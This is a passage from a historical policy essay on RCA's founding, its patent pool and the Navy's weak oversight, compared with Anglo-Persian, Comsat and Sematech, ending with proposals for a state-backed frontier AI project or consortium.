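RCA's sales department had to agree on each design with two separate manufacturers and place orders months ahead, so it was often left with outdated sets while small companies sold newer ones. By 1924 some 300 companies were making radios, many without any patent rights.

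RCA's share of this market was therefore much smaller than its share of the patents. According to the FCC, RCA sold $11.3 million of equipment in 1922, about 19 percent of the $60 million that Maclaurin gives for the whole industry. The same comparison puts its share at about 14 percent in 1924. These shares may be too low, because RCA sold to dealers and Maclaurin's totals may be at retail prices. Even so, a family buying a radio in 1924 had plenty of choice, which RCA spent the next few years trying to reduce.

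RCA's treatment of seventeen small manufacturers shows most clearly what it wanted. Armstrong's lawyers had licensed them to use his feedback circuit at a royalty of 5 percent of net sales, and most or all of them held these licences before Westinghouse took over his patents. In August 1922 David Sarnoff, RCA's commercial manager, reported to the partners' patent committee on talks with the group. The manufacturers were willing to pay 15 percent if RCA did not limit how many sets they sold. The committee wanted a limit, and recommended breaking off the talks and bringing enough lawsuits "so that if one defendant goes out of business, time will not be lost".

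A patent owner is entitled to be paid, and 15 percent was a generous offer. RCA rejected the offer in a year when it could not fill its own orders, so a cap on the other manufacturers would have left some people without a radio.

Tri-City Electric of Davenport, Iowa, was an early defendant. Its partners had started by assembling sets in a cellar and were soon supplying the mail-order company Montgomery Ward. Westinghouse argued that the firm's licence to sell to "amateurs" did not cover sales to wholesalers. The courts disagreed, but found that the firm had no right to subcontract the manufacturing.

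Other companies tried to invent around RCA's patents. Professor Hazeltine of the Stevens Institute of Technology, who had designed a receiver for the Navy during the war, developed the neutrodyne circuit. Feedback sets howled when badly tuned and disturbed the neighbours' reception. The neutrodyne avoided this problem, and each station always came in at the same point on the dial. It went on sale in the spring of 1923, a year before RCA had a comparable improvement ready. RCA sued, lost in the district court and won on appeal in 1927. The fourteen companies behind the neutrodyne also restricted access, charging $6,000 for admission to their group and then closing it to new members.

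It is harder to say whether the pool slowed invention overall. In about 1928, Radio Broadcast observed that nobody was spending much on tubes and circuits that would avoid RCA's patents. But Maclaurin found that few of the smaller companies did any research, while the pool's members ran the best laboratories in the industry, including the one at General Electric that produced an improved loudspeaker in 1925.

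Broadcasting also set the partners against one another, because their agreements had not provided for it. AT&T claimed that every station needed its licence, at a fee of $500 to $3,000, and it refused to connect its telephone lines to rival stations. When an arbitrator ruled that AT&T had no rights in broadcasting, the company produced a legal opinion that the agreement would break the antitrust laws if read that way. The two sides settled in 1926, which deprived listeners of one of the few contests in radio between companies of similar strength. AT&T sold its New York station to RCA for $1 million and left broadcasting, and the partners again divided the business into exclusive fields.

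### The Federal Trade Commission and the courts

Resentment of RCA's lawsuits led the House of Representatives to order an inquiry. The resulting Federal Trade Commission report (1924) is dated 1 December 1923. According to the summary in Radio Broadcast, RCA had an absolute monopoly on tube sales until Fleming's patent expired, and was now suing the seventeen Armstrong licensees, arguing that their sets were plainly meant for use with its patented tubes. The Commission warned that victory for RCA "will prevent all competition in the sale of complete sets". It also found that, because of RCA's agreements with foreign governments and companies, practically no message from abroad could reach the United States except through RCA.

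The Commission then filed a formal complaint against eight companies. Time's *Radio Monopoly?* reported that the complaint accused them of planning to keep control of the industry after the existing patents expired. According to *A Short History of Radio*, General Electric's president, Gerard Swope, replied that his company had gone into radio communication to free the country from foreign domination. His reply fairly explained how RCA came to own the overseas stations, but hardly explained why RCA would not sell a tube to an American shipowner. The Commission dropped the complaint in 1928.

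By then RCA had changed its policy. In 1927, after winning the neutrodyne case, it offered licences to set manufacturers at 7.5 percent of the net selling price. A minimum royalty of $100,000 kept small firms away, although Maclaurin writes that RCA never charged it. The licences at first excluded the superheterodyne, the best receiver of the day, and required manufacturers to use RCA's tubes in new sets. A federal judge ruled that the tube clause broke the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, and Time's *RPA v. RCA* reported that the Supreme Court let the ruling stand. From 1929 RCA licensed any reputable company. The Department of Justice nevertheless sued RCA and its partners in 1930, and in November 1932 they accepted a consent decree, a settlement without a finding of guilt. General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their 51 percent of RCA's shares and withdraw their directors, according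 to Time's *Big Pool Punned*, and from then on they paid the same rates as outsiders for the pooled patents. The cross-licences became non-exclusive. RCA had meanwhile cut its royalty to 5 percent and the minimum to $10,000.

### Would compulsory licensing have been enough?

The government could have ended the stalemate by requiring patent owners to license any competent manufacturer for a reasonable fee, with a court or arbitrator setting the fee if the two sides could not agree. Several companies could then have made triodes from 1920, each paying the others for their inventions.

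The industry had just worked under a similar rule. During the war, manufacturers could use any patent to fill government orders, which let them produce tubes in quantity. But because nobody had set the fees in advance, patent owners spent years suing for them.

RCA's licences are the best evidence of what an open system would have done, because from 1929 the company came close to running one. By 1940 it sold about 1.7 million of the 11.8 million sets that American companies produced, or 14 percent. Philco, a battery company that had entered the business in 1928 by buying a small licensed firm, sold nearly as many. The average price of a set fell from $136 in 1929 to $47 in 1932. The Depression and the arrival of small table radios explain much of the fall, but so does competition among the licensees. RCA still collected about $7 million in royalties in 1929, by the government's estimate,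 so open licensing could evidently pay for a good deal of research. But RCA's other income suffered, and Maclaurin writes that the Depression and the licensees together drove the company's profits almost to nothing.

This does not prove that the same system would have worked in 1920. RCA opened its licences under legal pressure, after most of the basic inventions had been made. AT&T might have been slower to share its patents in 1920 without an exclusive field in return.

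Setting a fair fee would also have been difficult. In 1932 Philco split itself into a manufacturing company and a selling company, and paid RCA royalties only on the lower price that the manufacturing company charged the selling company. Philco and RCA fought over this in court until 1939, when Philco won and RCA cut the rate for everyone to 2.25 percent. But Philco kept making radios throughout the dispute. The shipowners of 1920 had a much worse problem, because they could not get tubes at all.

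A general rule would have needed an act of Congress, and Congress was slow to legislate on radio. The Navy could have sought a narrower commitment from the companies, which wanted its goodwill and to which it could offer patents. Those who wrote the draft charter had expected RCA to license reputable manufacturers, but nobody wrote this into the 1920 agreements. In letters in January 1920, the Navy asked General Electric and AT&T to settle their differences so that the public could buy tubes. If it had also asked them to supply all buyers on equal terms, they might have refused or taken longer to sign. It was still worth asking, since a few months' delay would have done less harm than two years of a closed market and the lawsuits that followed.

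Open licences would have done less for competition in overseas messages, because a rival with every patent in the pool would still have needed foreign partners to receive its messages. Westinghouse had strong patents of its own in 1920, but when Samuel Kintner, the head of its radio company, sailed to Europe to find partners, RCA had already signed up the important ones.

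## Who could hold RCA to account?

Rear Admiral Bullard attended RCA's board meetings as a guest without a vote. Archer reprints the letters that set up the arrangement. In one, Bullard told Nally, RCA's president, that he expected to "present and discuss informally" the government's views on radio. Neither the by-law nor the letters gave him a veto or required him to report to anyone on what he heard.

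In its letter to President Wilson, the Navy Department explained why it wanted an officer there. Bullard was to protect the Navy's communications with the fleet and help solve shared technical problems before anyone wasted money on them. The department also wanted RCA to stay under American control. The letter does not mention prices, patents or the treatment of other companies.

How long Bullard kept attending is unclear. Howeth writes that he went to 29 of the 32 meetings held between 14 January 1920 and 28 July 1931. The second date must be wrong, because Bullard was dead by 1929 and Howeth's source was a journal issue of October 1923. The year may be a misprint for 1921, which would mean a meeting every two or three weeks, a believable pace for a company that was signing one agreement after another. In *A Short History of Radio*, Gerard Swope of General Electric says that a government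 representative sat on the board "for some time after its organization", so the arrangement had evidently lapsed by the time he was answering the Federal Trade Commission's monopoly charges.

Whatever the end date, Bullard missed only three meetings, and RCA began refusing tubes to its rivals while he was attending. Howeth records no objection from him, though Bullard may have objected in private or thought the matter outside his job. He had wanted a strong American radio company like RCA, and in 1923 he wrote of his pride in having helped to develop "such strong control of radio activities". He and Hooper both turned down jobs at RCA and accepted no payment for their help, so the company does not appear to have bought his loyalty.

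### The Navy complains by letter

Hooper made most of the complaints, in personal letters to Young. On 11 December 1920 he wrote that several people at RCA were determined to monopolize radio equipment and were thwarting the efforts of General Electric and the telephone companies to serve the government and the public.

Young answered on 13 January 1921 that Hooper was expecting too much too soon, and asked for patience while he built up team spirit in the company. Four days later Hooper sent a longer list of grievances, this time naming Sarnoff. Hooper was partly to blame for Sarnoff's position, because in 1919 he had advised Young to take over American Marconi's staff intact, although many other naval officials disliked the idea.

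In the same letter Hooper argued for two strong companies in the ship-to-shore business, with shipowners free to choose between them. He warned that if RCA persisted with its plans, the result would be "the Department's withdrawal from any agreements now observed by the Government". Hooper's papers contain no reply.

The Navy seems to have had little to withdraw. Daniels had never signed the charter, RCA had turned down the Navy's patent exchange, and the company had been running its large stations since March 1920. The Navy could still have refused to help RCA abroad, but nine months after making his threat, Hooper was helping RCA negotiate in France.

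The Navy's engineering bureau tried again on 25 April 1921, writing to General Electric and AT&T to criticise the restrictions on tubes for merchant ships. RCA responded indirectly, by hinting at lawsuits against commercial users who put tubes in other companies' equipment.

Young also broke a promise to get the government's official agreement before Westinghouse joined RCA. Hooper had advised this during the negotiations, when he still believed in a monopoly and so was not trying to stop the deal. Young had not obtained the agreement when Westinghouse joined on 30 June 1921.

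RCA's directors relaxed the restrictions on tubes in April 1922, sixteen months after Hooper's first letter. The Navy's complaints probably helped bring about the change, because Congress had not yet ordered its inquiry. But the directors kept enough conditions that one rival chose to risk a lawsuit rather than accept them.

Hooper had got quicker results from American Marconi. He recalled that around the start of the First World War, Nally asked him why the company received so few government orders. Hooper replied that there were "a lot of things about your company we do not like". Howeth writes that American Marconi changed its sales methods and became a valuable supplier during the war. The Navy could press the company this way because it had other companies to buy from, but by the middle of 1921 most of them were RCA's partners.

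The public heard little about this. In June 1922 Radio Broadcast published Hooper's article praising Young's patriotism. On 3 June Hooper wrote privately to Young that RCA would have had an easier time, and would not have turned the public against it, if it had followed his advice. Young replied three days later that he would not claim RCA's steps had been "one hundred percent wise".

### The dispute over China

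Hooper's opinion of monopoly changed within six months of the Westinghouse deal. On 21 December 1921 he briefed Elihu Root, an American delegate to the disarmament conference in Washington. According to his memorandum of the meeting, he told Root that monopoly was "a very bad thing" because it held back technical progress, fair prices and service to ships. With Westinghouse inside RCA, he could name only one American company still able to compete over long distances, the Federal Telegraph Company of California.

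Federal was relying on China. On 8 January 1921 it had agreed with the Chinese government to build one station for messages across the Pacific and four for traffic inside the country. *Economics of the Radio Industry* (Jome, 1925) adds that Federal and the Chinese government would operate the stations together for ten years, and that China would pay with a bond issue. There was plenty of demand for a new route. The United States had a single cable across the Pacific, and its operator had told a Senate committee that its messages were eight days behind.

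Washington helped Federal meet a condition of its Chinese contract, which required the company to own the patents on its equipment. Federal had sold those patents to the American government in 1918, and the government returned them at the State Department's request. In exchange, the government kept an irrevocable licence to use Federal's existing and future patents, terms the Navy never got from RCA.

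Young did not want another American company in international radio. British, Japanese and Danish interests also held concessions in China, and he proposed to bring everyone into a consortium modelled on the one he had just negotiated for South America. Jome reports that RCA had the right to nominate the South American consortium's neutral chairman, who could break ties as well as use his veto. Young argued publicly that a consortium would give China a direct service within a year and keep the country open to all the principal powers.

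He put this to Root in a letter on 12 December 1921. He added that if the government did not want a consortium, it should support Federal in building the Chinese stations, but RCA should own the American end of the circuit.

Edwin Denby, who had succeeded Daniels as Secretary of the Navy, gave the Navy's first answer on 16 December. He told the Secretary of State that he approved of the plan in general, provided that the governments concerned agreed and nobody got a monopoly of transpacific radio in the United States. Five days later Hooper was urging Root to support Federal alone, arguing that it would look after American interests in China better than a company with worldwide concerns. By Hooper's account, Root concluded that a monopoly was trying to use him and said he would send the correspondence to the Secretary of State.

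Young wrote Denby a six-page reply, saying that waiting for several governments to agree would cause confusion and delay. On the second condition, he argued that competing American stations would be "in the interest of the foreigner". This argument had some merit, because many countries had a single radio company or ministry, which could play two American firms off against each other. But it applied to every route and had no time limit, so it would have justified keeping out all of RCA's rivals permanently.

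Young also complained that he did not know which department had authority over radio, because several were trying to deal with it and their policies often conflicted. Denby answered sharply that President Theodore Roosevelt had given the Navy that responsibility in 1904, and that RCA would have to accept the results if it sought advice elsewhere. He objected to international pools and suggested that American companies might divide the work for a time. One could serve the Pacific, another the Atlantic and a third South America, and they could compete on the same routes later if cables became less important.

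Young had a point about who was in charge. The Secretary of Commerce issued the licences, the State Department dealt with foreign governments, and the Navy had just given two different answers in a week. China was not an isolated case. Radio Broadcast (1922) reported that civilian and military members of the American delegation to a radio conference in Paris had backed radically different recommendations, even though the government had supposedly settled its policy beforehand. Herbert Hoover was Secretary of Commerce in January 1923, when Lamm (1923), a Washington correspondent, reported progress on a radio bill under a headline announcing the end of a "Hoover-Denby Fight".

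On 11 January 1922 Root told Young that the conference could not take up the matter. Jome attributes the consortium's failure partly to a "lukewarm" Navy, but Denby's second letter was more negative than that word suggests. Hooper was firmer still, telling Young in June that he would never recommend a compromise on the principle that communication between the United States and China was a matter for those two countries alone.

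The Navy seemed to have won, but Federal was running out of money. The Chinese government's position had worsened so much that its bonds looked hard to sell in the United States. Federal asked RCA for help, according to Jome, and on 8 September 1922 the two formed a joint company to build the Chinese stations. RCA took 70 percent of the stock and Federal 30 percent. Young became chairman, and the American end of the circuit was to be an RCA station.

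Young therefore got the fallback he had proposed nine months earlier, plus a controlling share of the stations in China. The Navy had kept foreign companies out of the venture but lost the only American competitor that Hooper could name. The licence it had kept on Federal's patents protected the Navy's own use of them, and Howeth mentions no condition that would have stopped Federal from joining RCA. To keep Federal independent, the government would probably have had to provide money or guarantee the bonds. The Chinese Minister of Communications approved the partnership in July 1923, but his government then delayed the work for years.

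### Why the Navy had so little leverage

Howeth traces the Navy's loss of influence to Daniels, who failed to support his subordinates in 1919. A signed charter would have helped, but the Navy's officers also gave their help before securing anything in return. By March 1920 they had stopped the alternator sale and helped to push the British out of American Marconi, and the government had handed back the stations. None of this was easy to undo. When Hooper began to complain nine months later, he was asking for favours, and RCA no longer needed much from him.

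The government could not credibly threaten to nationalize RCA either. According to Jome, the agreement under which RCA acquired American Marconi's assets provided that they would go back to American Marconi if the government took RCA over, except in war or a national emergency. Most of the cross-licences between RCA and its partners similarly returned patent rights to their previous owners. In peacetime, then, the government would have got a radio company without most of its stations and patents. Congress could perhaps have bought these separately, but it would have had to deal with each owner. The companies had good reason to protect themselves. Archer counts at least four bills for government ownership of radio that were before Congress when RCA wrote its by-laws.

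RCA's shareholders were unlikely to hold the company to account on the Navy's behalf. According to Jome's figures, General Electric and Westinghouse together held 46 percent of the votes at the end of 1922. As RCA's suppliers, they benefited when it kept other manufacturers out of the market.

### Congress, the trade commission and the courts

Other parts of the government eventually imposed limits on RCA that the Navy had failed to get, but they took much longer than a dissatisfied customer could wait.

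Congress began with the patent inquiry. On 22 February 1923, White presented a House committee's report on the proposed inquiry, *Radio patents* (White, 1923). That December, the Federal Trade Commission printed the main contracts in full in its report, so outsiders could now read terms that RCA and its partners had agreed up to four years earlier.

When the Commission later brought charges, Swope argued in defence that the government had known all about RCA's contracts and that its own nominee, Bullard, had sat on the board. Knowing about the contracts did not mean approving them, and Bullard had no power to approve anything, but his presence made it harder for officials to claim surprise. The Navy's letters to the patent owners in January 1920 weakened the government's position in a similar way. At the Senate hearing in 1929, Hooper testified that the letters had indirectly started the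 cross-licensing system, while a senator tried to establish that the Navy had not been directly responsible for it.

| Step | Date | Time since RCA's founding |
|---|---|---|
| House committee reports on the proposed patent inquiry | February 1923 | 3 years 4 months |
| Federal Trade Commission reports | December 1923 | 4 years 1 month |
| Congress creates a radio regulator | Early 1927 | More than 7 years |
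| Federal Trade Commission drops its own monopoly complaint | 1928 | More than 8 years |
| Department of Justice sues | 1930 | More than 10 years |
| Consent decree separates RCA from its manufacturing partners | November 1932 | 13 years |

Some of the delay was reasonable, because Congress needed to know who held the patents before it could decide what to do. The pressure also had effects before the last case ended, since RCA was licensing any reputable manufacturer by 1929. But all of these steps came too late for a shipowner who could not get tubes in 1920. The Fleming patent expired in November 1922, three months before the House committee reported.

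Bullard returned to radio policy in 1927. A newspaper item headed *Radio* names him as the President's choice to chair the new Federal Radio Commission, which was to run radio for a year and then have the final say in disputes. The appointment was awkward because he had helped build the largest company in the industry and had written proudly about it. Representative Ewin Davis of Tennessee soon accused the commission of doing the bidding of the large broadcasters. Bullard died before serving half of his six-year term.

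## Did other companies set up with the state's help do better?

The 1919 settlement failed the government, perhaps because it had no statute behind it, because Bullard had a seat but no vote, or because it relied on a single company controlled by its own suppliers. RCA's history does not show which of these explanations is right, but three other ventures help to separate them. In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company and put directors with a veto on its board. Congress created the satellite company Comsat by law in 1962. From 1987 the American government paid about half the costs of Sematech, a research consortium of rival chip makers.

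### Anglo-Persian: majority ownership and a veto

Anglo-Persian, which later became BP, produced oil in Persia, and the Royal Navy wanted a secure supply for its ships. Under an agreement of 20 May 1914, the British government put £2.2 million into the company. According to The Spectator (1914), almost all of it went into ordinary shares, which made the government the majority owner. The Admiralty did not disclose the price it would pay for the oil.

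The company's new articles let two government directors block any resolution at a board or committee meeting. The Treasury appointed both, one to represent the Admiralty, and they turned to those departments for instructions, as the Chancellor told Parliament (Hansard, 1922). The other directors could appeal against a veto, but only to the Treasury and the Admiralty, so the appeal protected the company from a government director who acted on his own but not from the government itself.

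The Treasury explained how it meant to use the veto in a letter of the same date, which Hansard (1929) prints in full. It would not narrow the power itself, but it promised to use it only on matters of general policy, and gave four examples:

- company activities that affected foreign, naval or military policy
- a sale of the business or a change in its status
- new exploitation, including the choice of sites for wells
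- sales of oil to foreigners, or unusually long contracts with other buyers that might endanger the Admiralty's supply

Otherwise the Treasury would leave Anglo-Persian to run its business, and it would consider the company's financial interests, in which it now had a large stake. None of this was legally binding. The government decided how far to involve itself in Anglo-Persian's affairs, whereas at RCA the directors had decided this.

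No government seems to have used the veto in its first fifty years. Hansard (1965) records the Chancellor, James Callaghan, telling Parliament that governments had always kept in close contact with the company but had "never interfered formally in its affairs". This doesn't rule out informal pressure, since directors who can block anything may get their way without a vote. But the government's conduct in 1929 and 1951 suggests that it gained little from its position.

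In March 1929 the Prime Minister, Stanley Baldwin, rejected a suggestion that the government should make the company cut its petrol prices. He told Parliament that British prices were in line with world prices, and cited the assurance in the Treasury's 1914 letter, which became public only then. The veto would have been a poor tool for lowering prices anyway, because it could only block the board's decisions.

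The second episode was more serious because it concerned the oil supply. Beck's *The Anglo-Persian Oil Dispute 1932-33* describes an earlier dispute between the company and Persia that drew in the British government. After the Second World War, Britain's limits on company dividends threatened to reduce Persia's income from the oil. According to The Annual Register (1951), the company offered extra payments in 1948 to make up the difference. The government had strained the company's relations with Persia through a general economic policy, without using its seats on the board.

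On 12 April 1951 the Treasury wrote to the company about the worsening situation in Persia and asked for "mutual consultation in good time" (Hansard, 1977). This was an odd request from a majority owner with two directors on the board. Persia nationalised the company's operations that year.

Members of Parliament found out little about what the government's two directors had done. In November 1952, one asked what the two had reported to the government about the company's difficulties. Reginald Maudling, answering for the Treasury, refused to say. In the same exchange, he said that the government held about 56 percent of the ordinary stock and could appoint two of the twelve directors (Hansard, 1952).

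Anglo-Persian gave the Navy a supply contract, and the government, as majority owner, could have stopped a sale to foreigners more reliably than RCA's ownership limit could. But a majority stake could not protect oil wells in another country, and it did little for competition because the Treasury now shared in the company's profits. The directors answered to ministers, but ministers would not tell Parliament what they had learned from them. *Strong, united and independent*, a 2016 article on British policy in Iran, says the company kept a high degree of independence despite its majority owner.

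### Comsat: a company created by law

Congress used the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* to settle in advance most of the questions that RCA's founders had left to the company. The Act authorised a private, profit-making corporation to take part for the United States in a worldwide satellite system. NASA would launch the company's satellites if the company paid the cost. The Act did not provide for the government to own shares.

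Comsat's board had fifteen directors. The President appointed three, with the Senate's consent, for three-year terms. The communications carriers, the telephone and telegraph companies that would use the satellites, elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so even a company as large as AT&T could not fill all the carriers' seats by itself.

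The directors appointed by the President had no veto and were easily outnumbered, so the American government had less power on Comsat's board than the British government had on Anglo-Persian's. Its main powers lay outside the board. The FCC had to make sure that every authorised carrier could use the system on fair and equal terms, and that suppliers could compete for the company's orders. It could regulate charges, and Comsat needed its approval to borrow or to issue more shares after the first offering. Comsat had to tell the State Department whenever it began business negotiations abroad. If the company acted against the purposes of the Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it.

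These rules would have helped the shipowners whom RCA refused to supply with tubes, since they had no regulator to complain to.

The Act also limited ownership more strictly than RCA's articles had. Carriers together could hold no more than half of the voting shares, and no other shareholder could hold more than 10 percent. Foreigners could own at most 20 percent of the shares not held by carriers, which came to 10 percent of the company when the carriers held their full half.

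Comsat's weak point was the carriers' conflict of interest. AT&T, ITT and Western Union were among the companies that held half the shares, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. They were also Comsat's customers, and those that owned undersea cables competed with it, which gave them a reason not to hurry the development of satellites. Congress had limited this conflict but not removed it.

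Comsat still got satellites into service quickly. It was formed in February 1963 and launched its first, Early Bird, in April 1965. In a booklet for its fifteenth anniversary, COMSAT (1978) claimed to have fulfilled its responsibilities under the Act, but it was judging its own performance. The government did not have to rely on Comsat completely, because the Act allowed separate satellite systems for special government needs.

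The Act allowed additional systems if the national interest required them, so Comsat was not guaranteed a permanent monopoly. For about two decades, however, Comsat was the only American company with direct access to Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the global system. In November 1984 President Ronald Reagan decided that competing international systems were in the national interest, which opened the way for private rivals.

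Congress later undid much of the original arrangement. According to the U.S. Code, the sections on Comsat's board and financing, including the directors appointed by the president and the ownership limits, ceased to have effect on 17 March 2000. Other parts were to lapse once the FCC found that Intelsat's privatisation met certain conditions (U.S. Code, 2004).

The government acted more slowly on Comsat than on RCA. Reagan's decision came twenty-two years after the Act, while the Justice Department broke up RCA's partnership after thirteen years. But Congress had reserved the right to change the Act at any time, so it could end Comsat's privileges without first showing that the company had broken the antitrust laws.

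### Sematech: rivals sharing research

Sematech, the closest of the three to current plans for AI consortia, grew out of American fears of depending on Japanese chips. A Defense Department task force compared 25 semiconductor products and processes. It found Japanese companies ahead in twelve and American companies in five, according to *Federal Research* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office. Fourteen American companies founded Sematech in August 1987, and Congress authorised up to $100 million a year to match their contributions.

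Each Sematech member paid 1 percent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also lent engineers and worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment. Sematech could not sell chips, so its members kept competing with one another for customers.

Congress wanted industry to lead, and it limited the Defense Department's power to alter the research programme. The department's research agency, DARPA, attended board meetings without being a formal member, much as Bullard had at RCA. Congress also created an advisory council of seven business leaders and five officials. By November 1989 the council had not met, because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the President any names for the business seats.

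But DARPA, unlike Bullard, controlled the money. Before it began funding Sematech in May 1988, it made the consortium promise to produce a detailed operating plan and spend at least 20 percent of its budget on outside research, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992). Sematech's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had improved the planning without trying to manage every detail or turn the work towards defence. Sematech was probably more willing to listen to DARPA because it needed another $100 million the following year.

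#### Did the money pay for more research?

Companies tend to spend too little on research that also benefits their competitors. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, reasoned that Sematech should raise its members' total research spending if it committed them to more of this research, and lower it if it mainly kept the fourteen members from duplicating each other's work. They argued that only the first effect would justify a subsidy, because companies already have good reason to share costs.

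Irwin and Klenow used data on 71 firms from 1970 to 1993, including six Sematech members, and allowed for each firm's age and usual level of research. They found that members spent less on research than expected, compared with other firms, by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Using 1.4 percent as a representative figure, they calculated that Sematech had reduced research spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's total. They thought the members were getting the same knowledge for less money.

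These numbers are less reliable than they look. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang reran the analysis with the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One estimate, which counted all firms equally, fell from 1.04 percentage points to about 0.01, while another, which gave large firms more weight, stayed at about 1.5. They also found that twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips.

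Flamm and Wang then added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998, but the estimates remained very imprecise. They concluded that Sematech had probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat". They also disagreed with Irwin and Klenow about what such a fall would mean. If two companies share the cost of preliminary work, each might be able to afford a follow-up project it would otherwise have dropped, so cost-sharing can lead to more research. And a subsidy may be worthwhile even when it reduces total spending, if the public gains more from the research than the companies do.

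Overall, the evidence points to some saving, at least among the larger members, but nobody should rely on the $300 million figure.

#### Did Sematech rescue the industry?

American chip makers regained ground from Japan after 1987, and many people in the industry gave Sematech some of the credit. But Sematech can hardly have started the recovery. Irwin and Klenow found that the industry's profits began to recover in 1988, and Sematech installed its first manufacturing equipment only in October of that year. They suggested that other causes could explain most of the turnaround, including a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and the growing importance of microprocessors compared with memory chips.

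Sematech, a later example, is harder to dismiss. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, after investing about $17 million a year in Sematech. GAO expected Sematech to bring American manufacturers level with Japan in equipment by the end of 1992, although the original aim had been to overtake it. Irwin and Klenow's productivity figures varied too much to show whether Sematech had any effect.

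Flamm and Wang put most weight on the fact that the members kept paying after federal funding ended in 1996, and paid more than before. That is good evidence that the research was useful to them, but it also raises the question of whether they had needed the subsidy for so long. GAO had complained in 1992 that nobody had set criteria for ending it.

#### Who benefited from the consortium?

Sematech's clearest contribution to security was its support for American equipment suppliers. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American companies. Sematech shifted money towards the suppliers, and by 1991 about 48 percent of its budget supported outside research.

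Keeping the benefits American was harder. Sematech turned away the Japanese company NEC and an American subsidiary of Hitachi in 1988, but its members could form partnerships with foreign firms, and several did. In 1999 it reorganised as International Sematech, which came to have eight American and five foreign members.

The consortium did less harm to competition than RCA's patent pool, though small companies had grounds for complaint. The minimum fee was more than 1 percent of revenue for any company with sales below $100 million. At first, suppliers that developed equipment with Sematech's help could not sell it to outsiders for a year. After protests, Sematech replaced this rule in 1991 with one that gave members the right to buy first. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium. Most had received slight benefits at best, but five thought Sematech was helping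 the industry at least moderately.

Sematech's members could also leave on two years' notice, while RCA's main manufacturing agreements ran until 1945. Three had left Sematech by early 1993, complaining that it was giving money to equipment makers instead of developing better ways to make chips. Congress required regular reviews of Sematech's accounts. In one review, GAO cited an earlier finding that at least two members had included part of their contributions in claims for reimbursement.

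### Statute, equity and membership

| | RCA | Anglo-Persian | Comsat | Sematech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government money | None | £2.2 million, mostly for shares | None for shares | Up to $100 million a year |
| Government at the board | One guest without a vote | Two directors with a veto | Three of fifteen directors | DARPA, as a non-member |
| Main source of control | Goodwill | The veto and a majority stake | A regulator, the courts and Congress | Annual funding |

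A statute seems to have been the best protection for people outside the company. Comsat was the only one of the four companies whose customers had a legal right to fair access from the start. The Act did not bring competition quickly, but it gave officials powers they would otherwise have had to negotiate with the company they supervised.

Equity was most useful for preventing a change of ownership. It helped the British government less in learning what the company was doing, or at least in acting on what it learned. It also gave the Treasury a financial interest in the company's profits, which conflicts with protecting its customers.

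Sematech is a reasonable argument for having several members, because its members kept competing and could leave. But having several members is not enough, since RCA also had several powerful partners, and they used their agreements to divide the market. Sematech's members shared research without dividing up customers, which probably mattered more than how many members there were.

In all three cases the government also set its main terms before granting money or privileges, whereas the Navy helped RCA first and tried to bargain afterwards. This timing may explain more of the difference in results than any particular type of board seat.

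Three cases are too few to test these explanations properly, and each differed from RCA in several ways. Anglo-Persian depended on oil in a foreign country, Comsat had an experienced regulator from the start, and Sematech never had to run a public service. All three survived for decades, so a comparison that included ventures which collapsed early might make different arrangements look better. Nobody knows how Comsat would have behaved without its statute, or whether Sematech's members would have cooperated without federal money.

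## What kinds of AI champion or consortium have been proposed?

Most people who want to tie frontier AI companies more closely to the state would give the government either far more power than the Navy had over RCA or very little power. Some expect or want the US government to run a single project that builds the most advanced systems. Others want it to hold shares in several competing companies and leave the managers in charge. A consortium of companies and allied governments would fall between these two. Another forecast is that Washington will gain control gradually, without ever choosing one of these designs.

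### One project under the US government

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the idea of a single American AI project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to arrive very soon. He predicted that its importance for national security would lead the government to create a new version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and bring the country's frontier AI research into it. He thought the government could bring companies in through defence contracts or voluntary agreements instead of buying them.

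In a 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) cites the report in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* and defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive area. She assumes that the government has put all AGI development under its direct control, and asks how it could make the project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether such a project is likely or wise.

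Hastings-Woodhouse describes a legal route by which the government could take over frontier AI development without taking ownership of the companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the President can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can direct the supply of essential materials and services. The government might use these powers to take so much of the available computing capacity that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, and the companies would lose their most important activity. She notes that people dispute whether the Act would work this way in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

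The board she proposes would have much more power than Bullard had at RCA. Its members would be technical experts, and Congress would give them legal authority to approve or reject major decisions, such as training a new model or letting an existing one do more on its own. Staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and also whenever they increased effective compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods) by a set amount or a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Technical staff as well as managers could order an emergency pause. Anyone who disagreed with a safety decision could stay anonymous and have someone else argue their case.

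Such a board would have the veto and the regular reports that the Navy lacked at RCA. But it would sit inside a government project, and its independence would depend on Congress setting it up before the project was well under way. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the leaders to remain willing to give up the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely, which would be hard for a project whose founders had justified it as a way to beat China.

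No such merger had happened by the end of 2026. The leading companies were still raising money separately. In November, OpenAI received about $11 billion from investors, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

### A partnership with companies and allies

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the large AI companies. The partners would pay for shared computing clusters in the United States and use them for frontier training runs. They would start with a pilot, invest more if it went well, and eventually merge the remaining projects into the joint one.

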